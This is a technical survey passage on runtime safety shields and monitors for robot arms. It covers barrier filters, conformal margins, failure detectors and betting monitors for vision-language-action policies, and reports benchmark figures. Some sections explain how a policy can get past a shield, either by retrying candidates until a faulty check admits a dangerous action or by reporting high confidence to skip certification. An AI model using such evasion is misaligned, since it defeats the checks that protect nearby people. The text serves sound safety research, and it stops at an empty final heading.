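The shield's arithmetic was correct, but it used the estimated state $\hat x$ instead of the true state $x$. It established that $f(\hat x, a) \in R$, while the theorem requires $f(x, a) \in R$. Averaging several readings would reduce random noise, but it wouldn't correct the error from a badly calibrated camera that makes everything look 3 centimetres too far away.

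### Checking every state that fits the measurement

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, propose checking an action against every state that could have produced the measurement. Let $X(y)$ be the set of states consistent with the measurement $y$. The barrier inequality then has to hold for all of them at once:

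$$\max_{u}\ \min_{x \in X(y)} \big[\dot h(x,u) + \gamma h(x)\big] \ \ge\ 0.$$

The robot has to choose an action $u$ without knowing which possible state is the true one. If a person's hand could be on either side of the cup, swerving left would be safe in one case and swerving right in the other. Neither swerve is safe in both cases, so the arm has to stop.

Testing every state in $X(y)$ is usually too difficult for a program that runs in real time. Dean and colleagues therefore use a stricter inequality that needs only the estimate and a limit $\epsilon$ on its error:

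$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\lVert u\rVert\big) \ \ge\ -\gamma h(\hat x).$$

The constants $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ limit how fast the terms of the original inequality can change between neighbouring states. $L_1$ applies to the robot's motion without any command, $L_2$ to $\gamma h$, and $L_3$ to the effect of the command. A function $h$ is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if there is always a command that satisfies the stricter inequality. The paper proves that any controller satisfying this inequality keeps the true state inside the safe set, and tests the method on a simulated Segway.

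For the braking arm, suppose the speed is known exactly but the distance is not. Only the term $\gamma h$ depends on the distance, so the penalty is $\gamma\epsilon$, and the shield in effect treats the person as $\epsilon$ closer than the camera indicates. With $\gamma = 10$ and an error of up to 3 centimetres, the arm has to start slowing at an estimated 23 centimetres instead of 20. In the example above, it would already have been braking when the camera's estimate was 21 centimetres.

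Allowing for camera error can make the arm brake needlessly, because the camera may underestimate the distance as well as overestimate it. With a 3-centimetre error limit, the arm may slow down for anyone within 26 centimetres, although 20 would be enough. With a 10-centimetre limit, it may slow down for anyone within 40, so it would rarely reach full speed with a person beside the shelf. At low speed, the 3-centimetre limit can also make it stop as much as 6 centimetres short of an obstacle, so it might never be able to put the cup down next to a bottle.

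Sometimes no available command satisfies the stricter inequality. At 1 m/s and an estimated 12 centimetres, for example, even full braking fails it. Dean and colleagues' definition does not limit the strength of the command, but real brakes have a maximum. They mention a common workaround: letting the program violate the inequality with a large penalty in the optimisation. The program then always has a solution, but the theorem does not cover solutions that violate the inequality.

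The theorem also assumes that the measurement contains enough information to determine the state, and that the error of the learned estimate has a known limit. The first assumption fails when fingers are hidden behind the cup. If the estimate is "empty shelf", a small error margin around it also won't include the dangerous state, in which the fingers are there.

### Trying again until the shield agrees

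Engineers often know only that an estimate is probably close to the truth, so the shield's verdict is also only probably correct. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) analyses what happens when a policy can submit several candidate actions to such a shield. The preprint is a draft (version 0.5) and contains proofs but no experiments.

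Suppose that every candidate is dangerous and the shield wrongly admits each one with a probability of 5%. The policy submits them in turn, and the robot executes the first that the shield admits. If the errors are independent, the probability that a dangerous action gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40 \ \text{ for 10 candidates}, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92 \ \text{ for 50}.$$

The policy doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen. It only needs to keep trying, which is how many planners work.

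Independence is a strong assumption for a shield that relies on a camera, because it judges all the candidates from the same picture. If one misreading affected every candidate in the same way, the risk would stay at 5%. With ten candidates, it would reach 50% if the shield never wrongly passed more than one at a time. The draft gives both limits and concludes that a 5% error rate per candidate does not guarantee a 5% error rate for the robot.

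The effect disappears if the 5% applies to the whole set of admitted actions, so that the probability of the set containing any dangerous action is at most 5%. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the limit on executing a dangerous proposal to hold for every possible policy. A policy can execute a dangerous proposal only if the set contains one, and some policy would pick a dangerous action whenever the set contains one, so the worst policy's risk equals the probability that the set contains a dangerous action. "Dangerous" here means that the shield theorem's condition fails, which doesn't always lead to an accident. For preventing accidents, the condition on the set is therefore sufficient, together with a working fallback, but not necessary.

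One way to meet the condition combines statistics with Dean and colleagues' idea. The robot's software calculates a range of states that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the shield admits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the range contains the true state, every admitted action is safe, so the policy can submit 50 candidates without increasing the risk. The 95% probability must apply to all variables together. If the software instead calculates a separate 95% range for each of the arm's 14 joint variables, and the errors are independent, all 14 ranges are correct only about 49% of the time.

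Shields that calculate a set of allowed actions, as barrier filters do, already have this protection when the state is known. The problem arises when a learned critic or a random simulation scores each proposal separately. The policy also must not be able to bypass the check. The draft's example is a rule that skips certification whenever the policy reports high confidence. A policy that always reports high confidence would never be checked, so the guarantee would be worthless.

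### Two scenes that look alike

Certifying the whole set does not help the robot tell an empty shelf from one with fingers hidden behind a bottle. Moving the cup in is safe in the empty scene and dangerous in the other. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that every possible shield then satisfies

$$\underbrace{\alpha}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\beta}_{\text{uselessness}} + \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{distinguishability}} \ \ge\ 1.$$

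The risk $\alpha$ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield admits a dangerous action when the fingers are there. The uselessness $\beta$ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield refuses the movement when the shelf is empty. The distinguishability $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the observations from the two scenes, which is the largest difference between the two scenes in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the scenes look identical and 1 if the robot can always tell them apart.

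The proof starts with an empty shelf, where the shield admits the movement with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Replacing the empty scene with the dangerous one changes that probability by at most $\delta$, so the shield still admits the movement with probability at least $1 - \beta - \delta$. Since the movement is now dangerous, the risk is at least that high.

Suppose the arm should refuse at most 10% of harmless movements, so $\beta = 0.1$, and the bottle hides the fingers so well that $\delta = 0.2$. Any program using these observations then has a risk of at least $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. To lower the risk to 1% without refusing more harmless movements, the robot would need observations with $\delta \ge 0.89$, perhaps from a second camera behind the shelf. Looking again from the same place doesn't help if the two scenes produce identical images.

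Engineers can also remove the need to tell the scenes apart. A panel at the back of the shelf could prevent anyone from reaching in from behind. Or the arm could choose an action that is safe in both scenes, such as approaching slowly enough that contact with a trapped hand stays within the force limit. If no such action exists, the draft's design passes control to the fallback.

### A small risk at every decision

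The draft's bound for a whole run adds up the risks of the individual decisions:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the risk that the set of admitted actions is flawed at decision $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk that the fallback or the model fails for some other reason. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is one in a million and the cup arm makes ten decisions a second during an eight-hour shift. That makes 288,000 decisions, so even with $\eta = 0$,

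$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 8 \times 10^{-6} = 0.288 \approx 0.29.$$

This is an upper bound, and the true probability may be much lower. If a smear on the lens causes a thousand wrong decisions in a row, the sum includes all of them, although they may lead to only one accident. Still, the engineer can't claim more than 71% confidence in an accident-free shift from this bound. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the risk per decision would have to be about 3.5 in a billion.

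Wan, Xie and colleagues suggest avoiding the sum by using a range of states that contains the true state throughout the run with a stated probability. If that probability is 99.9% for a whole shift, and the shield makes no random choices of its own, the bound is 0.1% plus $\eta$, regardless of the number of decisions. Such a range will usually be wider, so the arm will make more needless stops. The 99.9% also has to hold whatever the policy does. An engineer who measures the camera's errors while running one policy can't automatically assume the same errors for a retrained policy, which may move the arm to places with worse lighting.

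### Barrier filters for vision-language-action policies

In 2025 and 2026, several teams added barrier filters to vision-language-action policies, which must get the positions of obstacles from images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these filters, AEGIS, and SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that most of the later papers use. SafeLIBERO takes 16 tasks from LIBERO and adds an everyday object as an obstacle, either near the object the robot has to pick up or directly in the robot's path. This gives 32 scenes, each run 50 times.

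At the start of a run, AEGIS shows the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. A barrier function based on the distance between the two ellipsoids limits each action, changing the policy's proposal as little as possible.

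Under the theorem in Hu and colleagues, the hand never collides with the obstacle if the assessment of the scene is accurate and the ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle. Even with perfect sensors, an ellipsoid may not enclose the whole obstacle, because the software removes outliers by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre. For a mug, those could include the handle. The theorem also doesn't cover the arm behind the hand, obstacles that the model did not name, or obstacles that move.

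Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by almost 10%. Other teams have since re-run it, and their results are broadly similar on average but vary widely between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) gives results for eight individual scenes, in which AEGIS avoided the obstacle in between 32% and 100% of runs. The paper's own method builds the safety constraint into how the policy generates actions. It averaged 84% in these scenes, compared with 75% for AEGIS and 23% for the policy alone, but did worse than AEGIS in four of the eight.

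### Using the policy's attention to find its target

A filter that treats every object as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking anything up. Park and colleagues solve this by using the policy itself to identify the target. A network such as $\pi_{0.5}$ contains many *attention heads*, components that weight different parts of the image, and one of them reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to approach. At every step, the filter exempts that object and treats all other movable objects as obstacles. If no object clearly gets the most weight, the filter exempts none.

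A segmentation model, trained further on objects of this kind, outlines each object and updates its position at every step, so the filter can follow moving obstacles. The filter protects only the hand. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate, and rely on experiments to show that it works.

The attention-guided filter was also tested in scenes where an object moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. It was compared with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the filter with the exact starting position had collisions in 71% of runs, compared with 76% without any filter and 27% with the attention-guided filter. With stationary obstacles, the filter with the exact starting position did better than the attention-guided filter, with collisions in 21% of runs compared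 with 27%.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that noisy depth measurements can make an ellipsoid too large or too small, and that the tracker can confuse objects when something blocks the view. They expect these errors to cause either needless caution or collisions. The filter also depends on the policy's attention, so it lacks the independence that makes shields attractive. If the policy mistakes a vase for the cup and reaches for it, its attention may well be on the vase, and the filter would then exempt the vase from protection. In Wan, Xie and colleagues' terms, information from the policy is harmless if it can only remove actions from the admitted set, but here it can also add actions.

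### Following one hazard with more of the arm

Agarwal builds on AEGIS but protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. As in AEGIS, a vision-language model names one hazard and the software fits an ellipsoid to it at the start. The software then tracks small image patches to move the ellipsoid's centre with the hazard.

The paper clearly distinguishes its theorem's conditions from its test conditions. The theorem assumes the stationary hazard and continuous control mentioned in the second section. It also requires that the robot's state and the hazard's shape are known exactly, that the robot starts out safe, and that a solution exists at every moment. The tested system meets few of these conditions, and Agarwal proposes adding limits on perception errors and a term for the hazard's speed.

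In one test, the hazard moved 30 centimetres away during the run. Replacing the cameras step by step with exact data from the simulator shows how much each part of perception matters:

| What the filter knows about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimate from the start of the run, never updated | 30.3% |
| Detected shape, tracked motion | 22.4% |
| Detected shape, exact motion | 20.2% |
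| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Perception errors therefore account for only about 4 of the 22 percentage points, although individual failures can be serious. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. The average collision rate did not change, so it would not have revealed these failures.

Small errors in the ellipsoid's position do little harm. The filter kept 92% of its benefit on stationary hazards when the ellipsoid was shifted by 2.5 centimetres, and 73% when it was shifted by 5 centimetres. In a small test on a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

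### A map of all occupied space

The filter in Wilkinson and colleagues doesn't need to name an obstacle. Depth sensors divide the workspace into small cells and mark each one as free or occupied. The software then solves Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ in free space, with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{ on every obstacle surface},$$

which yields a smooth function that is positive in free space and zero at the obstacles. This function serves as the barrier. The filter applies the barrier inequality at sample points all over the arm and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points, so that no part of the surface between two points can touch anything.

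When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds sample points around that object. In simulated tests, this raised the rate of collision avoidance from 76.7% to 91.2%. A filter that protects only the gripper would therefore probably miss many collisions in which the held object hits something.

Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the arm and the held object stay clear of all obstacles if the map never shows occupied space as free, the object doesn't move in the grip, and the motors follow the commanded speeds accurately. They attribute the collisions that still occurred in 8.8% of runs to obstacles the sensors never detected, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's invisible collision shapes, which can extend beyond the visible objects. The simulated sensors had no noise, so these figures do not include the measurement errors of real cameras.

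The filter can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. In one group of tasks, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept directing the robot to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In the group with the longest tasks, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 53.0%.

On a real arm, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras updated the map about 40 times a second while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The robot completed its task twice, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. However, the software calculates the function from its own map, so a positive value can't rule out contact with something missing from the map. To avoid mistaking the arm for an obstacle, the software deletes all sensor readings within a few centimetres of the arm's surface, so a finger that close could disappear from the map. A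 hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 centimetres between updates, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can only handle obstacles up to a certain speed.

### Training the policy to cope with corrections

A filter that pushes the arm off its usual path can leave the policy in a position that no demonstrator recorded. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real arm. An object blocked the direct path in two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. They used an AEGIS-type filter, with one detected obstacle, an ellipsoid around the hand and no moving hazards.

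Without the filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ and a version of GR00T collided in every run. The filter prevented all collisions, but $\pi_{0.5}$ then completed only 5% of its runs and GR00T 40%. The team then trained the policies on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths to the goal. With the filter on, success rose to between 65% and 75%. It rose to between 75% and 90% when the demonstrations also showed several ways around an obstacle. Success increased with the number of different ways shown, so the gain came from variety rather than from additional demonstrations.

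The paper's only theorem is that adding the new demonstrations to the old ones brings the training data closer to the situations the robot meets with the filter on, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those situations than the old ones are. This follows from the triangle inequality and does not concern collisions. $\pi_{0.5}$ learned some avoidance from the broader training, but not enough to replace the filter. In the sponge task without the filter, the policy avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacle arrangements and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

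With the filter on, the robot had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar arrangements. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate for similar runs is about 1.2%, much tighter than the 20 runs in each setting could provide alone. This bound applies only to runs with a single stationary obstacle that the detector can find.

### The theorems and the tests compared

The theorems mostly cover fewer hazards than the tests and assume much more favourable conditions. All the simulated results below are for $\pi_{0.5}$, and the figures from Park and colleagues are averages over their groups of tasks.

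| Filter | What the theorem covers | What the test covers | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, re-run by Agarwal | Hand and one fixed object, both fully enclosed | Stationary hazards | 83% → 31% | 60% → 65% |
| AEGIS, re-run by Wilkinson and colleagues | As above | Stationary hazards, named correctly | 77% → 27% | 49% → 68% |
| Park and colleagues | No formal certificate | Stationary hazards | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% |
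| | | Moving hazards | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm; one fixed, exactly known hazard | Stationary hazards | 83% → 27% | 60% → 60% |
| | | Moving hazards | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and a firmly held object; a map that misses nothing | Stationary hazards, noiseless sensors | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Huang, Chang and colleagues, filter only | Training data, not collisions | One stationary obstacle, real arm | 100% → 0% | 30–70% → 5–40% |
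| The same filter with broader training | As above | As above | 100% → 0% | 30–70% → 65–90% |

The papers count collisions differently, so it is a coincidence that so many filters end up at 27%. Agarwal counts a collision in any run where the hazard moves more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touches it. Counting only runs in which the robot touches the hazard lowers the rate for moving hazards from 54% to 13%. Wilkinson and colleagues ignore contacts in which the visible shapes do not overlap, unless the obstacle moves without any recorded contact. They also changed the success criteria and ran the controllers at 100 steps a second.

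Better cameras alone would not make these results match the theorems. With stationary hazards and exact simulator data, the arm still collided in 14% of runs under Agarwal's filter, compared with 25% when the filter used images and kept its first estimate. The remaining collisions must have other causes, such as the unprotected elbow, the object in the gripper, or movement between two commands. A measurement-robust barrier would make the arm more cautious without addressing these causes.

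## Learned and statistical monitors

The filters in the previous section measure danger as the distance between the robot and an obstacle. That distance does not indicate whether coffee is about to spill or whether a paper bag will tear when the arm lifts it by one corner. For hazards like these, engineers train monitors on examples. They also use statistics to decide how far to trust a forecast or an unverified certificate.

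### Hazards without a formula

An exact rule for spilling would need the fill level of the cup and the motion of the liquid, and one for tearing would need the strength of the paper at every point. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives further examples that don't reduce to a distance, such as toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack, or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. People can usually recognise these failures in a picture, so labelled pictures can replace an exact rule. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that marking an image as "failed" or "not failed" is much easier than saying how close the robot was to failing.

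A vision-language model could do the labelling instead of a person. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on images from 5,000 simulated runs, 88.6% of which contained a violation. A judge that labelled every run "unsafe" would be right 88.6% of the time, so accuracy on such data means little without separate figures for missed violations and false alarms.

### Filtering in a compressed space

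A *latent safety filter* turns labelled images into a shield. Engineers build it in four steps:

1. They train an encoder that compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*, often 512 numbers or more.
2. They train a *world model* $f_z$ on recordings of the robot. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. They train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the labelled images, so that it is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
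4. They use reinforcement learning inside the world model to compute a *reachability value* and a fallback policy that tries to keep this value high.

Ignoring randomness in the predictions, the value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f_z(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

A state's value is negative if the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing. Suppose the arm is lifting an open bag. The classifier gives +1 to "level", "tipping slowly" and "tipping fast", and −1 to "spilled". From "tipping fast", every action leads to a spill, so its value is $\min(1, -1) = -1$. From "tipping slowly", the arm can still level the bag, so the value is +1. The filter blocks any action that would take the bag from "tipping slowly" to "tipping fast", which the classifier alone would have allowed.

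This value resembles the function $h_\pi$ that So and colleagues compute for a fixed policy, except that it assumes the best available action at every step. If $V$ were exact, the states with $V \ge 0$ would form the largest possible invariant set. The networks only approximate $V$, so the filter has no formal guarantee.

A simple latent filter executes the policy's action if its predicted value is above a small threshold and otherwise switches to the fallback. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag. The unfiltered policy spilled the contents. The switching filter prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. Their own filter changes the action as little as possible, as a barrier filter does. Its rate of safe successes was 80%, compared with 38% for the switching filter.

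Two changes to the training made this possible. First, the team penalised steep changes in the classifier's output. Without this penalty, the output jumps from "safe" to "failed", so the value stays nearly flat until the last moment and can't be used to tell which of two actions is safer. Second, the team trained the value on actions from the ordinary policy as well as the fallback, because a fallback that never grasps the bag provides no data about grasping.

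Nakamura and colleagues prove that a smooth classifier yields a smooth value, and that the limit on the value's steepness is proportional to the limit on the classifier's. The theorem requires $\gamma L_f < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future steps and $L_f$ is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_f$ must stay below about 1.01. A bag that is starting to tip may well exceed this limit, so the experiment supports the method better than the theorem does.

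Training a separate filter for every hazard would take a lot of resources. Tabbara and colleagues train a single filter that takes the safety rule as text, and report fewer violations and partial transfer to rules absent from the training data. To replace an action, the filter samples several candidates and, among those that pass, picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. Because a learned critic scores each candidate separately, the filter is vulnerable to the retry problem that Wan, Xie and colleagues analyse. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), from the same team, shares one filter between robots with different bodies. The filter reduced collisions on a two-armed robot that was not used in its training, but it covers only collision rules.

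### When the camera misses the hazard

All of this assumes that an image is enough to identify a failure. Suppose the arm must not hand anyone a cup hotter than 60 °C. Coffee at 90 °C can look exactly like coffee at 40 °C, so the two cups have the same latent state and the same value. Even if the world model predicted every future image perfectly, the filter could not tell which cup is too hot.

The inequality from Wan, Xie and colleagues implies that a filter passing at least 90% of the cool cups must also pass at least 90% of the hot ones.

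The survey by Wan and colleagues describes follow-up work on latent filters with partial information. This work found errors in both the estimate of the current state and the predicted future, and proposed more conservative filters. Another variant avoids states unfamiliar to the world model. That would help with a strangely shaped bag but not with a hot cup, which looks familiar. To account for the heat, the robot needs either a temperature sensor or a latent state that includes past events, such as somebody filling the cup from a kettle.

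### A margin from 99 runs

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around any forecast, including one from a network that nobody understands. Suppose a program predicts the distance between the cup arm's hand and a person half a second ahead. Engineers record 99 runs and, for each, note the largest amount by which the forecast distance exceeded the true one. They use the 95th smallest of these errors, say 4 centimetres, as the margin.

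If the next run comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, so

$$\Pr\big(e_{\text{new}} \le e_{(95)}\big) \ \ge\ \frac{95}{100}.$$

For $n$ runs and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error. A 99% margin from 99 runs is the largest error recorded, and a 99.9% margin requires at least 999 runs. Each run contributes only one error because errors at successive moments of the same run are too closely related to count as independent draws.

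The 95% coverage is an average over future runs and possible sets of calibration runs, so the coverage from any one set may be higher or lower. With 99 calibration runs and continuous errors, the margin has about a one in 40 chance of covering less than 90% of future runs.

The average also reveals little about the run in progress. If a child stands beside the shelf in 5% of runs, the margin could fail in every one of those and hold in all the others, and the 95% figure would still be correct. The guarantee no longer holds if the engineers retrain the policy or move the arm to another kitchen, because the new runs come from a different source. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the runs occurred carries no information about their errors.

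### Predicting a broken rule

A forecast with an error margin can warn of a violation before it happens. Lars Lindemann and colleagues published one such method in 2023, which Wan and colleagues summarise. It predicts the next states, computes the robustness of a signal temporal logic rule on them, and uses the calibrated errors to put an interval around the result.

For example, suppose a rule requires the hand to stay at least 5 centimetres from the person. If the smallest distance forecast for the next half second is 10 centimetres, the predicted robustness is 5 centimetres. Subtracting the 4-centimetre margin gives a lower limit of 1 centimetre, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the smallest forecast distance is 8 centimetres, the lower limit is −1 centimetre and the monitor raises an alarm, although the hand may well stay far enough away.

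At full speed, half a second of warning gives 50 centimetres of travel, more than the 20 centimetres the arm needs. Predicting two seconds ahead would give more time, but people change direction, so the prediction errors would grow and the monitor would raise more false alarms.

Researchers have extended the method to cases where runs in service differ from the calibration runs by a limited amount. Nath and colleagues, also covered in the survey, calibrate a world model's predictions and the scores of its failure classifier, then plan only actions that stay within the resulting limits.

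### Detecting failures in vision-language-action policies

Some detectors monitor a policy's internal state for signs that a run is going wrong. SAFE trains a small network on the activations of a vision-language-action policy during successful and failed runs. The network converts the activations so far in a run into a failure score, and SAFE raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that varies over time.

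Other failure detectors use different signals. Sentinel checks whether successive action predictions contradict each other and uses a separate vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. FIPER combines a measure of how unfamiliar the observations are with a measure of uncertainty about the next actions. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs. Ward and colleagues use the uncertainty of a compact world model with 570,000 parameters. In tests that included recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables, their method's failure detection rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of the next-best learned method.

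SAFE and FAIL-Detect set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm but not the share of failures that the detector misses. A detector that never raises an alarm would meet this limit and miss every failure. Wan and colleagues note that these scores measure how familiar or reliable a behaviour appears under the policy, so a familiar-looking failure can go undetected. SAFE's limit on false alarms may not hold when engineers calibrate the detector on some tasks and use it on others.

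A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the cup arm fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a detector catches 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 16 failures, misses four, and wrongly flags 49 successful runs, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. The 16 correct alarms prevent accidents only if they come early enough for the arm to stop.

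### Betting against a certificate

An unverified learned barrier function may be wrong from the start, and a verified one may become invalid as the robot's brakes wear. Engineers can test both kinds while the robot runs. If the robot's motion is deterministic, a single step that violates the function's inequality shows that the function is invalid. With random disturbances, the inequality only has to hold on average, so the monitor needs evidence from many steps.

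The version for random systems reverses the sign used earlier, so high values mean danger. The function $B$ must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next, which makes it a *supermartingale*. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $B(x_0)$, the value at the start.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the last condition by betting against it. The monitor starts with an imaginary fortune of $M_0 = 1$. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$, and after the step it updates the fortune:

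$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

If the certificate is valid, no strategy in this game gains on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, even though the result is checked after every step. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*. An ordinary 5% test repeated at each of 300 steps could raise false alarms far more often.

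The stake can't exceed $1/B(x_t)$, because a larger one could make the fortune negative. At the maximum stake, the fortune is $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. If $B$ starts at 0.04 and only rises, the fortune can reach 20 when $B$ is 0.8, while the robot is still certain to be safe. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the fortune can reach only 10 by the time $B$ is 1, so the robot may enter an unsafe state without an alarm. The certificate had allowed a 10% chance of failure, so one failure is weak evidence against it. An operator therefore still needs a monitor that checks for the hazard directly.

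The team's strategy bets more when $B$ has recently been rising and bets nothing when it has been falling. With valid certificates for two simple systems and a limit of 5%, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

Their results with invalid certificates show that an alarm is only loosely related to danger. In one system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. In another, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm only reduced this to 23%.

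### How many dangerous runs the test catches

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on $\pi_{0.5}$ in three manipulation tasks. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the policy's commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box around the workspace. An alarm stopped the motors and locked the brakes.

They also varied the size of the fortune needed for an alarm. A threshold that is lower at the start catches fast failures but permits more false alarms:

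| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 of 180 |

In one run, the monitor raised an alarm at step 154. Without a stop, the arm left the workspace at step 206, so the lead time was 52 steps. In some other runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault, but with ten starting states for each task, there were probably only 30 such runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

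The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so an arm that places 200 cups a day could have ten false alarms a day. Engineers could keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5% by dividing the limit by 200, but the monitor's fortune would then have to reach 4,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, so the monitor would react later.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) applies betting to a wider range of certificates, including those for reaching a goal. Its false-alarm limit covers a run of any length. In one experiment, weakening a controller by 5% broke the certificate's condition at every step, but the three versions of the monitor detected this in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20%, all three detected the violation in every run, with typical delays of about 1,300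 to 2,300 observations. At the cup arm's ten checks a second, that would be two to four minutes.

The paper also gives a theorem on detection. Scale each step's evidence to lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that it averages at least $\varepsilon$ while the violation lasts. If one of the monitor's strategies bets $\varepsilon/2$ and holds capital $\rho$, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ after

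$$N \ \ge\ \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\rho\gamma}$$

observations, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\rho = 1$ and both probabilities at 5%, that is about 4,800 observations, or eight minutes for the cup arm. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes it half an hour. So there is a limit on missed violations, but only for violations that are strong enough and last long enough, and a collision needs less than a second.

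If the arm slips only near a wet patch on the shelf, averaging observations over the whole run can hide the problem. One of the monitors gives more weight to past observations from states near the current one. Across 18 settings with three controlled systems, it raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for a monitor that weights all past observations equally.

### Repairing a policy from its alarms

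Engineers can also use alarms to find where a policy needs more training. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) run a policy, collect the states in which it breaks the safety rule or its certificate fails, and retrain the policy and certificate networks on those states. A second monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, given a limit on acceleration, so that training can also use states just before a failure.

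Yu and colleagues tested their repair method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on unsafe states raised this to 96.61%, and adding certificate violations raised it to 99.13%. Certificate violations are useful because they often appear before the drone is in danger. But even at 99.13%, the drone would be in unsafe states for about a second of a two-minute flight, and the barrier function still violated its inequality about 9% of the time. The repaired policy comes with no guarantee, whereas the repair tool ReachECO returns a controller only with a proof.

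Cao and colleagues used the runs they had collected to correct the actions of $\pi_{0.5}$. With the same faults, unsafe runs fell from 83 to 1 out of 180, and completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. However, the tests repeated the same faults and the same ten starting states per task, so they don't show how the policy would cope with a new fault.

### Who checks the monitor?

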